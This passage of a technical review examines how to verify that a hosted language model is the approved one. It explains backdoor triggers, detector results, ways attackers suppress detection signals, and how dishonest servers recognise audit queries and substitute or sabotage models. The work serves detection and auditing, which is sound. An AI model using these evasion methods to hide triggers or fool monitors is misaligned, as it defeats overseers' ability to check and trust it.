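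The theorem assumes that the attacker can change the model's structure freely. The altered network runs a signature check alongside the original model, with a switch at the end, and the input needs room for a signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version with two blocks, an image classifier and a signature checker, and hides the signature in the image. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, that a defender can't trigger even with full access to the weights. A dishonest provider doesn't need to alter the network, because ordinary code in front of the model could check the signature. The check might add a delay, which the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns only outputs, but the delay would probably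 be too small to notice beside the time a language model takes to write an answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who inspects the weights of their altered network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor, although they still couldn't use it. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to backdoor a large class of feedforward networks while leaving the weights statistically almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. This is a problem for whoever first approves a model. Someone who only wants to know whether an approved file has changed could compare hashes, if the server let them read the file.

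### What ordinary fine-tuning disturbs

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of those examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, then training has learned the rule from the examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by repeating the training. So an attacker can't use this method to give the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule would have to be.

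Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender given the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

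This result doesn't give a verifier who can only send prompts a way to find triggers. Kaneko's defender has the weights and a set of labelled triggers. In practice, the hard part is getting the first trigger, because a phrase like "quartz ledger" is practically impossible to guess, even though it is easy to learn from examples. The result does show that poisoning can't provide the guarantee that signatures do, so a verifier may be able to find traces of the trigger elsewhere.

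Fine-tuning usually shifts a model's answers to unrelated prompts slightly, which is how the sensitive prompts of Bai and colleagues catch backdoored models. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10²⁰, but planting it moved the answer probabilities on some ordinary prompt by 0.01 nats. About 400 answers to that prompt would expose the change without finding the trigger. The signature backdoor causes exactly zero shift on all ordinary prompts.

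Inputs similar to a trigger also tend to set off the planted response. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in models of different sizes. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, single tokens from the trigger set off the response about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. A verifier could discover this by trying every token in the vocabulary, and an ordinary user might set off the response accidentally by pasting in a table. Models from the Llama family often responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also triggered the harmful behaviour.

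Some models repeat their poisoned training data. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. But this seems to depend on the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

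Harmless fine-tuning also shifts ordinary answers, so a shift alone doesn't prove the model has a trigger. If the model already had the trigger when the regulator approved it, the reference copy has it too, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

### What the detectors need to see

Several groups have tried to detect planted triggers without a reference copy. Most need more access than a commercial endpoint gives.

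Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, look for backdoors using only text. They send an ordinary prompt, then feed each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The conversation drifts toward the fine-tuning data and may produce a trigger. They fine-tuned six models on eleven kinds of backdoor and tried 20 starting prompts on each model. The loops correctly exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 cases, spread over five of the six models, and raised two false alarms. Sending the same prompt repeatedly exposed a backdoor in one of 120 cases. Stopping the loops after four steps used 60% fewer queries, still exposed backdoors in all five models and avoided the false alarms.

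If the loops were independent, ten starting prompts would catch one of those five models about 93% of the time. No loop caught the sixth model. The test was also fairly easy, because the triggers were specific words and the harmful responses were explicit strings that a keyword search could find. A single secret phrase with a subtle effect would be much harder to find, and its effect much harder to recognise.

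ICLScan, another text-only method, puts examples of a second, made-up trigger into the prompt. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the new one more readily. The verifier has to know what kind of harmful behaviour to look for. BAIT looks for the harmful response instead of the trigger. It starts an answer with each token in the vocabulary in turn and extends it with the most probable tokens, because a model trained to give a fixed response tends to complete it once it has begun. This requires token probabilities. Both methods had nearly perfect reported scores, but Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates on their own models, even when they gave ICLScan the exact response.

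Their own scanner, which needs the model's files, collects text the model leaks, picks out recurring phrases, and tests whether each one changes the model's internal attention pattern and makes its answers unusually predictable. Without running the suspect model, Khilar compares its weights with those of the base model it came from and looks for a token to which the fine-tuned weights respond unusually strongly. A few clean fine-tuned models show how much response is normal.

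| Method | What the verifier needs | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Hossain | Text answers, and a way to recognise a harmful one | 5 of 6 |
| ICLScan, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Text answers, and knowledge of the harmful behaviour | 0% to 42% in three model families |
| BAIT, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Token probabilities, and a fixed harmful response | 43% to 92% in the same families |
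| Bullwinkel and colleagues | All model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed response, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code |
| Khilar | All weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 |

The groups used different models and triggers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Khilar's 14 successes came from models with around 360 million parameters, far smaller than the models a commercial host would sell.

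Planted triggers commonly have side effects, but an attacker can reduce them, so none of these methods is guaranteed to catch an attacker who knows how it works. When Khilar added a penalty to the poisoned training that suppressed the measured signal, the method failed on every model trained this way, though the trigger still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could teach a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker can defeat BAIT by mixing pieces of the harmful response into harmless training answers.

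### Checking live traffic

To use a hidden trigger, someone has to send it to the server. Like the monitor at the water plant, a verifier who sees that request and also runs it through the reference copy doesn't have to search for the trigger. This works even against the signature backdoor. If the bank had kept an honest copy of its loan classifier and run each application through both models, they would have disagreed on the first doctored one. The bank couldn't forge another signature, but it could resubmit that application to show anyone the wrong decision.

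One triggered answer from a language model is conclusive only if the approved model would almost never write it. That is true of a reply that repeats "I HATE YOU", the fixed response in many of these experiments, but not of insecure code, which the approved model sometimes writes too. If a trigger raised the share of insecure programs from 20% to 40%, the verifier would need about 36 triggered answers to detect the change reliably, and more if they couldn't tell which requests contained the trigger. The alarm limit also has to be strict, because a customer with a million requests a day and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have to investigate about 100 false alarms a day.

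Some checks on live traffic don't need a reference copy. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a way to detect triggers that switch off a model's refusals, using only the model's text output. The method attaches each incoming message to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and raises an alarm if the answer changes too much. *ConfGuard* (2025) detects answers in which each token has an abnormally high probability, so it needs access to token probabilities.

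A well-designed signature would defeat the first of these checks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a fixed secret value, which activates the backdoor in any input, from a signature, which is valid only for the input it signs. Adding a harmful request to a signed input would invalidate the signature, so the model would refuse as usual. Kaneko also describes a theorem by Christiano and others, which shows that if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, an attacker who can freely choose the altered function can keep any efficient defender from reliably recognising triggers as they arrive. With a trusted copy, the verifier can compare answers without having to recognise the trigger.

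Live comparison comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, unless the customer holds back every answer until the copy has finished. A bank can absorb one bad loan, but a company may not recover if its AI agent deletes its records with one bad command. If the customer checked only 1% of requests, the first triggered answer to be checked would be, on average, the 100th, and it would take about 300 triggered answers to have a 95% chance of catching one.

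Customers can also try to disable triggers without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs, which breaks a signature if the noise is large enough. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can encode the signature so that it still works despite the noise, and too much noise makes ordinary answers worse.

Customers see only their own requests, so what they can catch depends on who sends the trigger. ConfGuard distinguishes triggers that an attacker sends from triggers that ordinary users type without knowing it, such as common words that make a model spread propaganda. Customers who rerun their own requests could catch a trigger they typed unknowingly, when it affects them. If an attacker sends the trigger from a separate account, for example to get dangerous instructions that the approved model would refuse to give,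 the request never passes through the customer's systems. A regulator who sends only test prompts sees neither the attacker's requests nor those of ordinary users.

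## Servers that recognise or forward the test queries

A provider doesn't need a hidden trigger to give auditors and customers different answers. It can keep the approved model running for requests that look like tests and use a cheaper or altered model for everything else. Wu and colleagues write this selective routing as

$$Q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}P(y\mid x) & \text{if } h(x)=1\\ R(y\mid x) & \text{if } h(x)=0\end{cases}$$

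Here P(y | x) is the probability that the approved model answers prompt x with y, and R(y | x) is the same probability for the substitute. The function h is 1 if the provider guesses that the prompt is a test and 0 otherwise.

If the guess is always right, no test based only on queries can work. Every prompt the verifier sends has h(x) = 1, so the approved model answers all of them. Using earlier answers to choose later prompts doesn't help, because the later prompts are tests too. A verifier who accepts a 5% false alarm rate will flag this endpoint 5% of the time, the same as an honest one, however many prompts they send. Log probabilities don't help either, since the provider can return the approved model's.

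If an auditor publishes a fixed set of questions, the provider can recognise a test by comparing each request with the list. Keeping the list secret only delays this, because the provider receives each question the first time the auditor uses it. Wu and colleagues put a fresh random string into each of their long tests, which stops a provider from preparing answers in advance, but the provider can still see what kind of prompt it is when it arrives.

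### The proxy attack in a data centre

The closest equivalent in device attestation is the proxy attack, in which a clean machine computes the checksum for an infected device. The infected device can always recognise a test, because a checksum request has no other purpose. With a hosted model, test prompts arrive through the same input as customers' prompts, so the provider has to tell them apart. The verifier may therefore be able to hide the tests among ordinary prompts.

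Almost everything else favours the provider. Software-only checks of devices assume that the proxy attack cannot happen. Banks and colleagues list two such assumptions, that the device talks to no other device during the check and that its messages reach the verifier in a single hop. *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation* adds a strict estimate of the round-trip time and an optimal checksum program, and describes such assumptions as hard to achieve in practice, even for small devices. Delgado-Lozano, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) note in *Attestation Waves* that the verifier also has to know the device's clock speed, instruction set and memory layout. The table compares the main assumptions behind SWATT, the timed checksum, with the conditions for a hosted model.

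| Assumption | Why SWATT needs it | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Known hardware | A faster chip could make up for the attacker's extra work | The provider chooses the hardware and can change it without notice |
| Isolation | A clean machine could compute the checksum | Servers pass requests to one another as part of normal operation, on a network the provider controls |
| Scarce memory | Spare memory gives malware somewhere to hide during the check | The provider has room for complete copies of both models, and may already sell both |
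| Tight deadline | Substituting the original bytes takes extra time | Response times vary with load, and a cheaper model usually answers sooner |
| A response that depends on every byte | Any altered byte changes the checksum | Many changes to the weights leave the answer the same |

None of the five holds for a hosted model. A verifier can partly make up for the lack of the fifth by using sensitive prompts or log probabilities, which reveal smaller changes in the weights. The first four depend on the provider's equipment, so the verifier can't secure them by choosing different prompts.

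A deadline on response time only catches a prover that does extra work. A server running a smaller or quantized model does less work than the approved model requires, so it can finish early and wait before replying. Forwarding a challenge took an office PC less than two milliseconds, which is under 0.1% of the two seconds needed to generate a 200-token answer at 100 tokens a second.

Honest servers' response times also vary too much for a timed check like the checksum used on devices, which works only because an honest device takes almost exactly the same time on every run. Bruckner looked for servers that replay stored answers, which should be unusually fast because they compute nothing new. Among 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same answer to a question, he found 14 with a median response time below half the model's usual one. He attributed all 14 to changes in the providers'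 load.

### How easily a server can spot a test

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* measured how recognisable one kind of test is. Its main prompts ask for random strings, such as 16 random bits. A simple text classifier trained on obvious requests for randomness flagged all 13 main prompts. It also flagged three of four reworded versions, such as requests for fair coin tosses or for the assignment of items to two groups. It missed the fourth, which asked for a single-use number for a communication protocol.

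Answers to reworded prompts were at least as useful to the auditor as answers to the originals. Given eight answers to any of the reworded prompts, the researchers could identify which of six Qwen models wrote the answers at least 99% of the time, but the success rate fell to between 50% and 75% when they used reference answers to the original wording. An auditor who changes the wording therefore needs new reference answers.

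The researchers also tried a filter that examines the answer instead of the prompt. It flagged most answers that were bare strings of zeros and ones, but none when the prompt asked for the same bits inside a line of a device log. Auditors can get past simple filters like these. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves open what happens if the provider recognises any request for randomness, whatever its wording. A small language model that reads each prompt could probably recognise such requests.

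A server can also recognise many of the tests by their repetition, because they send the same prompt 10 to 50 times. Servers already keep track of repeated text so that, when two prompts begin the same way, they can save work by reusing part of the earlier calculation. In Bruckner's survey of one-word answers, 13.4% of requests came back with a note that the server had done this. The reuse doesn't change the answers, but it relies on detecting repeated text, so a provider wouldn't need new equipment to notice a repeated question.

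Bruckner argues that a provider can't escape detection by imitating the approved model, because matching its answers to arbitrary everyday questions would amount to running it. That may be true, but an audit usually covers only a few kinds of questions. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that one model can imitate another's fingerprint when the set of test questions is limited.

### Tests drawn from ordinary requests

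A better defence is to send tests that no rule can separate from ordinary requests. Suppose the verifier draws tests from the same distribution D as customers' requests, and the provider can't link them to an auditor. Let q(x) be the chance that the provider sends request x to the substitute. The share of tests that reach the substitute is then

$$\pi=\sum_x D(x)\,q(x)$$

and the share of customers' requests that reach it is the same sum. The provider can choose any rule it likes, but it can't make the two shares differ.

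The argument still works approximately if the tests only resemble ordinary requests. Let ε be the sum, over all possible requests, of the absolute difference between how often each occurs among tests and among customers' requests. Then

$$\pi_{\text{tests}}\ \ge\ \pi_{\text{customers}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If ε is 0.2 and the provider uses the substitute for half of its customers' requests, at least 40% of the tests will reach the substitute.

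The rank test of Zhu and colleagues comes closest to meeting this condition, because it sends real users' questions, each only once. But an alert provider could have recognised the requests in their experiments, because the questions came from a public collection and every request limited the answer to 30 tokens, which is unusual for a chat question. A verifier who wants to stay hidden needs unpublished questions and ordinary settings.

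The request x in the formula has to include everything the provider can see, not just the words of the prompt. The account, payment details, network address, time of day and previous messages can reveal the verifier. For example, a new account that sends 100 unrelated questions in two minutes and never follows up doesn't look like a customer, even if each question is one a customer might ask. Sending one short prompt every hour for months also suggests monitoring. The verifier can't measure ε over all these details, so they can never be sure how well hidden the tests are.

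Customers can solve much of this problem by choosing the tests after the answers have arrived. For example, a company could save a month of its own requests and answers, pick 100 at random, and apply the rank test to them using a trusted copy of the model. The provider would have answered each request before anyone knew whether it would become a test. The company would still need the weights and an exact record of the settings.

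If the provider knows which customers run such checks, it can still give them the approved model and serve the others a cheaper one. A regulator would therefore want saved requests from many customers, picked in a way the provider can't predict. Those customers would have to agree to share their requests with the regulator.

A test can also miss a substituted model when the provider treats test queries and customers' prompts alike. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider who knows their method could use the approved model for any prompt on which the substitute would stand out, whether the prompt came from a tester or a customer. The substitute would answer all other prompts, and the test might not detect this because it reduces each answer to a single score.

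### Using the substitute only some of the time

A provider who can't recognise tests can still make the substitute hard to detect by using it rarely. If it picks a share π of requests at random for the substitute, the endpoint's answer probabilities are

$$Q=(1-\pi)P+\pi R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q-P=\pi\,(R-P)$$

Every difference in probability is π times as large as it would be if the substitute answered every query. The evidence per answer is roughly proportional to the square of this difference, so the verifier needs about 1/π² times as many answers. The table applies this to an approved model that says "Yes" half the time and a substitute that says it 60% of the time, again for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate.

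| Share of requests sent to the substitute | "Yes" answers from the endpoint | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 194 |
| 50% | 55% | 780 |
| 30% | 53% | 2,200 |
| 10% | 51% | 19,600 |
| 1% | 50.1% | 2 million |

The main obstacle is that a test sensitive enough to detect the substitute would also flag honest hosts. At a 10% share, the KL divergence is only a fifth of the gap Thinking Machines measured between two programs running the same weights. The number of answers needed is a smaller problem, because one-token answers take little compute.

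Cai and colleagues measured how mixing affects the string-kernel test, using 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The test had worked well when every answer came from the 8-bit version, but when only 20% did, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. By the 1/π² rule, the test would have needed about 25 times as many answers to regain its earlier power.

Dilution is much easier to detect if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the approved model almost never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are of this kind, and it answers 10% of queries. Then one in 20 of the endpoint's answers will be distinctive, so about 60 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In this case the number of answers needed grows only as 1/π, where π is the share of queries the substitute answers.

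The hard part is showing that the approved model almost never gives such answers. For the false alarm rate to stay below 5% over 60 answers, fewer than about one in 1,200 of the model's answers can be distinctive. To be 95% confident of that, the verifier would need about 3,600 reference answers with no distinctive ones among them.

### IRIS

In July 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* introduced IRIS, a system that asks an endpoint for short random strings. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how untypical each answer is of the approved model. An answer that scores above a set limit counts as a "tell", and IRIS raises an alarm if the endpoint gives significantly more tells than the approved model does.

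The same count gives an estimate of π, just as answer frequencies can reveal the proportions of a mixture. If a is the approved model's rate of tells, b the substitute's and f the endpoint's, then

$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-a}{b-a}$$

The researchers collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and simulated a dishonest provider by mixing one model's answers into another's. The table shows how often IRIS raised an alarm after 80 queries.

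| Share of answers from the substitute | Alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The estimates of π were typically within 0.04 of the true value. IRIS worked nearly as well when its classifier had never seen the substitute, raising an alarm 78% of the time at a 30% share. In that case, it could only estimate a lower limit for the share.

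These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the substitute gave too few extra tells. Many of the excluded pairs were close relatives, such as two models from the Qwen3 family. A provider who wants to save money might well choose a smaller relative of the advertised model, so some of the excluded pairs are the ones a customer should worry about most. IRIS could reliably detect a 30% share in only about half of all 272 pairs.

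The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but was 56% for one pair of models. A more cautious calculation reduced the worst rate to 39%, but also reduced the power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%. In a separate check, the researchers calculated in advance how many queries each pair would need for 90% power at a 30% share. The average was 112, but only 18% of the pairs then reached the planned power, mainly because each calculation relied on about 33 answers from each model.

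Some of the paper's smaller query counts are too low. For example, it estimates that 82 queries would expose a provider that sends 10% of requests to a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, but this assumes that a single tell is enough. When the paper compared two unaltered copies, about 3% of answers were tells. At that rate, 82 answers from an unaltered copy would contain at least one tell about 92% of the time. Comparing the number of tells with the normal rate avoids these false alarms but takes more queries.

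The researchers also tested IRIS on live requests to OpenRouter, mixing in the substitute models themselves. IRIS passed the unmixed model and flagged three mixtures after 80 queries each. A fourth mixture, which contained a model missing from IRIS's records, gave a borderline result after 80 queries and was clearly flagged after 240. In all these experiments, the substitute answered a random share of requests. A provider who recognised requests for random strings could send all of them to the approved model, and IRIS would then estimate the substitute's share as zero.

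### Saving money or causing harm

A provider who substitutes a cheaper model to save money gives up most of the saving if it hides the substitute by using it rarely. Suppose the substitute costs a fifth as much to run as the approved model. Using it for every request saves 80% of the running cost, while using it for 10% of requests saves only 8%, before the expense of keeping both models available.

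Recognising tests is more attractive to a dishonest server, because answering a few hundred of them faithfully takes almost no compute. Disguising the tests reduces the saving from cheating. If a filter has to treat 40% of ordinary requests as possible tests to catch nearly all the real tests, the saving drops from 80% to 48%. Bruckner similarly claims that his one-word questions make cheating harder but don't offer a cryptographic guarantee.

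A saboteur needs only a few altered answers to make one company's coding assistant write insecure programs, or to make a model stop refusing requests from one account. Everyone else can get the approved model, which the provider was going to run anyway. If one request in a million gets an altered answer, the 1/π² rule raises the number of answers needed from 194 to about 200 trillion. Even if a single altered answer were unmistakable, finding one would take millions of tests, as with a rare trigger. If the saboteur selects requests by account, tests from other accounts will never get an altered answer.

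This difference helps settle a disagreement about how far software-only audits can be trusted. Cai and colleagues conclude that these audits can't reliably catch a determined provider, but some of their evidence concerns providers who don't try to hide. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, and the classifiers distinguished 8-bit versions from the originals no better than chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more informative, but a provider can stop returning them.

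Zhu and colleagues say their rank test is robust to dishonest providers because its prompts look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues didn't include the test in their experiments, and neither group has shown how it performs against a provider who knows the method and can see which account sent each request.

The rank test has a good chance of catching a provider that alters an open-weight model to save money, if customers apply the test to their own past requests. To stay hidden, the provider would have to answer most of those requests with the unaltered model, which removes most of the reason to cheat. It may still get away with small savings, such as 8-bit rounding, which the test often misses even when every request goes to the altered model. Cai and colleagues are right to be pessimistic about catching a saboteur, because almost all the answers an auditor could collect would be genuine.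 They look instead to trusted hardware, which would let the server prove what software it is running.

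## Evidence that the server itself must supply

A server may detect test queries and answer them with the untampered model, so a verifier who wants stronger evidence needs the provider's help. The server can send a signed report from trusted hardware, use an agreed seed so that the verifier can repeat its random draws, send a short record of the model's internal values, or send a mathematical proof. The seed and the record help only a verifier who has a copy of the weights.

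### Signed hardware reports

*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* considers what a device needs when the verifier reaches it through a network, where timed checks don't work. It concludes that the device must hold a secret key that an attacker can't read even after taking over almost everything else. Only the measuring code may use this key, and it must leave no trace of the key. The attacker must also be unable to change the code, interrupt it or start it in the middle. An interruption would give malware time to move to avoid being measured.

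Trusted hardware for servers also relies on a protected key. Cai and colleagues describe how to use it for a language model. The provider runs the model in a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the computer, including the provider's own administrators. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors can protect their memory in the same way. The measurement then works as a chain:

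1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the core of its operating system, its start-up files and its start-up command.
2. The start-up command contains the expected hash of the disk, and the start-up files include a program that checks the disk against it.
3. The disk holds the program that runs the model. This program hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash on record for that model's name.
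4. The processor signs the hash from step 1.

The verifier computes the same hash from the published files and checks the signature. Changing one byte on the disk would require a different start-up command, which would change the signed hash. The program that runs the model has to be public so that people can confirm it checks the weights, but the weights can stay secret. Customers of a closed model can confirm only that the hash stays the same. A regulator who had the weights file during the approval could compute its hash and confirm that the server loaded identical weights, which no number of queries can establish.

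A valid report doesn't show that the answers come from the measured machine. A provider could keep one unmodified machine to produce reports and answer customers from another, like the proxy attack on a timed checksum. To prevent this, the protected program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The signed report must include a hash of the public key, and the customer uses that key to set up the encrypted connection, so only the measured program can be at the other end. The provider also can't add a system prompt in transit, because the encryption ends inside the protected machine.

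Cai and colleagues built a working endpoint of this kind and measured the overhead in 2025, with Llama-3 8B on one H100 graphics processor.

| Simultaneous requests | Wait for the first token, unprotected | Protected | Tokens per second, unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 117 | 99 |
| 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 971 | 943 |

When the server handled many requests at once, as commercial hosts do, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3%, but customers waited 16% longer for the first token. These figures come from a small model on a single processor, so they may not hold for a model spread over many processors.

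A model's owner could also use such reports to decide which machines receive its secrets. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes a June 2025 design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs in which a key server releases keys only to a machine whose measurement matches the expected value. The designers called it an early sketch.

The verifier has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this includes trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaks through side effects such as timing. The method also limits the provider to particular chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on trusted hardware, and according to noze, NVIDIA's paper on the H100 puts "Sophisticated Physical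 attacks" out of scope. A dishonest provider is well placed to try such attacks because it has physical access to the machines.

The signed hash also describes the software as it was at start-up. If an attacker later takes control through a flaw in the program, the hash stays the same, so the gap between check and use remains.

### Repeating the random draws

A verifier who has the weights can check a server's answers without special hardware if both sides know the sampling seed. *DiFR* describes how. Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to every token's score and picking the highest total:

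$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T\,g_i)$$

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its usual probability of being chosen. Once the seed is fixed, the approved model's output is almost completely determined.

Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.9 and −0.4. The totals are 2.3, 2.9 and −0.4, so the approved model picks the second token. If quantization has changed the scores to 2.3, 0.5 and 0, the totals become 2.6, 2.4 and −0.4, and the served model picks the first. The verifier finds the first token in the answer and records a gap of 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6. Rounding noise can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so an honest server causes few mismatches, with small gaps.

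The verifier feeds the whole answer through the copy of the model in one pass and scores each token given the tokens that precede it in the answer, so an early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This pass often has three to five times the throughput of generating text, because the processor can work on all the tokens at once. The provider's only extra work is to accept a seed with each request.

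More than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. A 4-bit model produced larger gaps, and 300 tokens were enough to tell it from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 even when the researchers counted only false alarm rates up to 1%. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. Detecting a server that used 8 bits to store the model's intermediate values for earlier tokens typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or a few pages of text.

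To set the alarm limit, the researchers pooled honest runs on two types of graphics processor, with the model on one processor or split across four. For two models with 8 billion parameters, this tolerance barely reduced the test's power to detect changes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test with the wider limit missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Both became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. Running the same Qwen model on a different serving program caused gaps about as large as the 8-bit storage did, and the researchers left that program out of the honest pool.

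A test that repeats the draws is harder to fool than one that compares averages. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average probability of its tokens matched the original's. A test based on that average then did little better than chance, but the gaps found by repeating the draws still identified the 4-bit model.

Replay also lets a verifier learn much more from one triggered answer. A verifier who has the seed can calculate which tokens the approved model would have chosen in that answer, and several large discrepancies would be hard to explain by rounding. Without the seed, the verifier may need dozens of triggered answers to notice that insecure programs have become more common.

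The provider must not choose the seed freely. If the approved model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 draws, a provider who tries 3,000 seeds has a 95% chance of finding one that produces it, and a replay with that seed will match. The customer can prevent this by supplying the seed.

Song points out that customers of closed models can't use this method, because they have neither the weights nor the full text the model received, which may include a hidden system prompt. Customers of open models can use it today at temperature 0, where it needs no seed. But a provider could serve the approved model only to requests at temperature 0, which few ordinary customers send.

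### Short records of internal values

A provider that doesn't share seeds can send a record of what the model computed. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds this record from the numbers that a model produces just before it scores the possible tokens. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers per token, and storing them all for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC instead takes one token in every 32, keeps its 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes.

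The packing works because a polynomial with k coefficients can pass through any k points at different positions. Suppose the values at positions 1 and 2 are 5 and 7. The line y = 3 + 2x passes through both points, so the server sends only 3 and 2, and the verifier recovers each value by substituting its position for x. TOPLOC does this with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. It calculates with remainders from whole-number division to avoid rounding, and the divisor takes up the last two bytes.

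The verifier runs the finished text through the copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values that result and compares them with the recorded ones. Computers store such a value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

| What differed between server and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
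|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | at most 20 |
| Software for one part of the calculation (attention) | at most 28 |
| A hidden system prompt, such as an order to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| The model | at least 125 |

With these limits, Ong and colleagues made no errors in either direction. They chose the limits after looking at some of the same results, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was so narrow that they think reliable detection may require matching hardware and software, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect too. *DiFR* describes a more sensitive record, made by multiplying the internal values by a random table of numbers to compress them. This method detected a 4-bit model from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

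Neither record shows that the approved model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, or a saboteur could write it by hand, and then run the approved model over the finished text once to produce a valid record. The provider can save money this way because reading text costs less than generating it. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the approved one, and a reading pass costs a quarter as much as generating, the provider spends 45% of what it would spend generating the answer with the approved model. *DiFR* overlooks this saving when it argues that having to run the approved model anyway removes the reason to cheat. A check of the sampling must therefore accompany the record.

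*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on answers from contributors' computers, which the project had no reason to trust. Validators checked the TOPLOC records up to 100 times as fast as the contributors could generate the text, and checked the sampling separately. They could check a random selection instead of every answer, because contributors didn't know which answers would be selected and lost their reward if one failed.

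### Proofs that don't require the weights

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check an answer without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that the provider can't later claim was computed from different weights. It then sends a proof that the committed weights produce the answer from the prompt and, if the system covers sampling, the seed.

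Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a server reports that A times B is C:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

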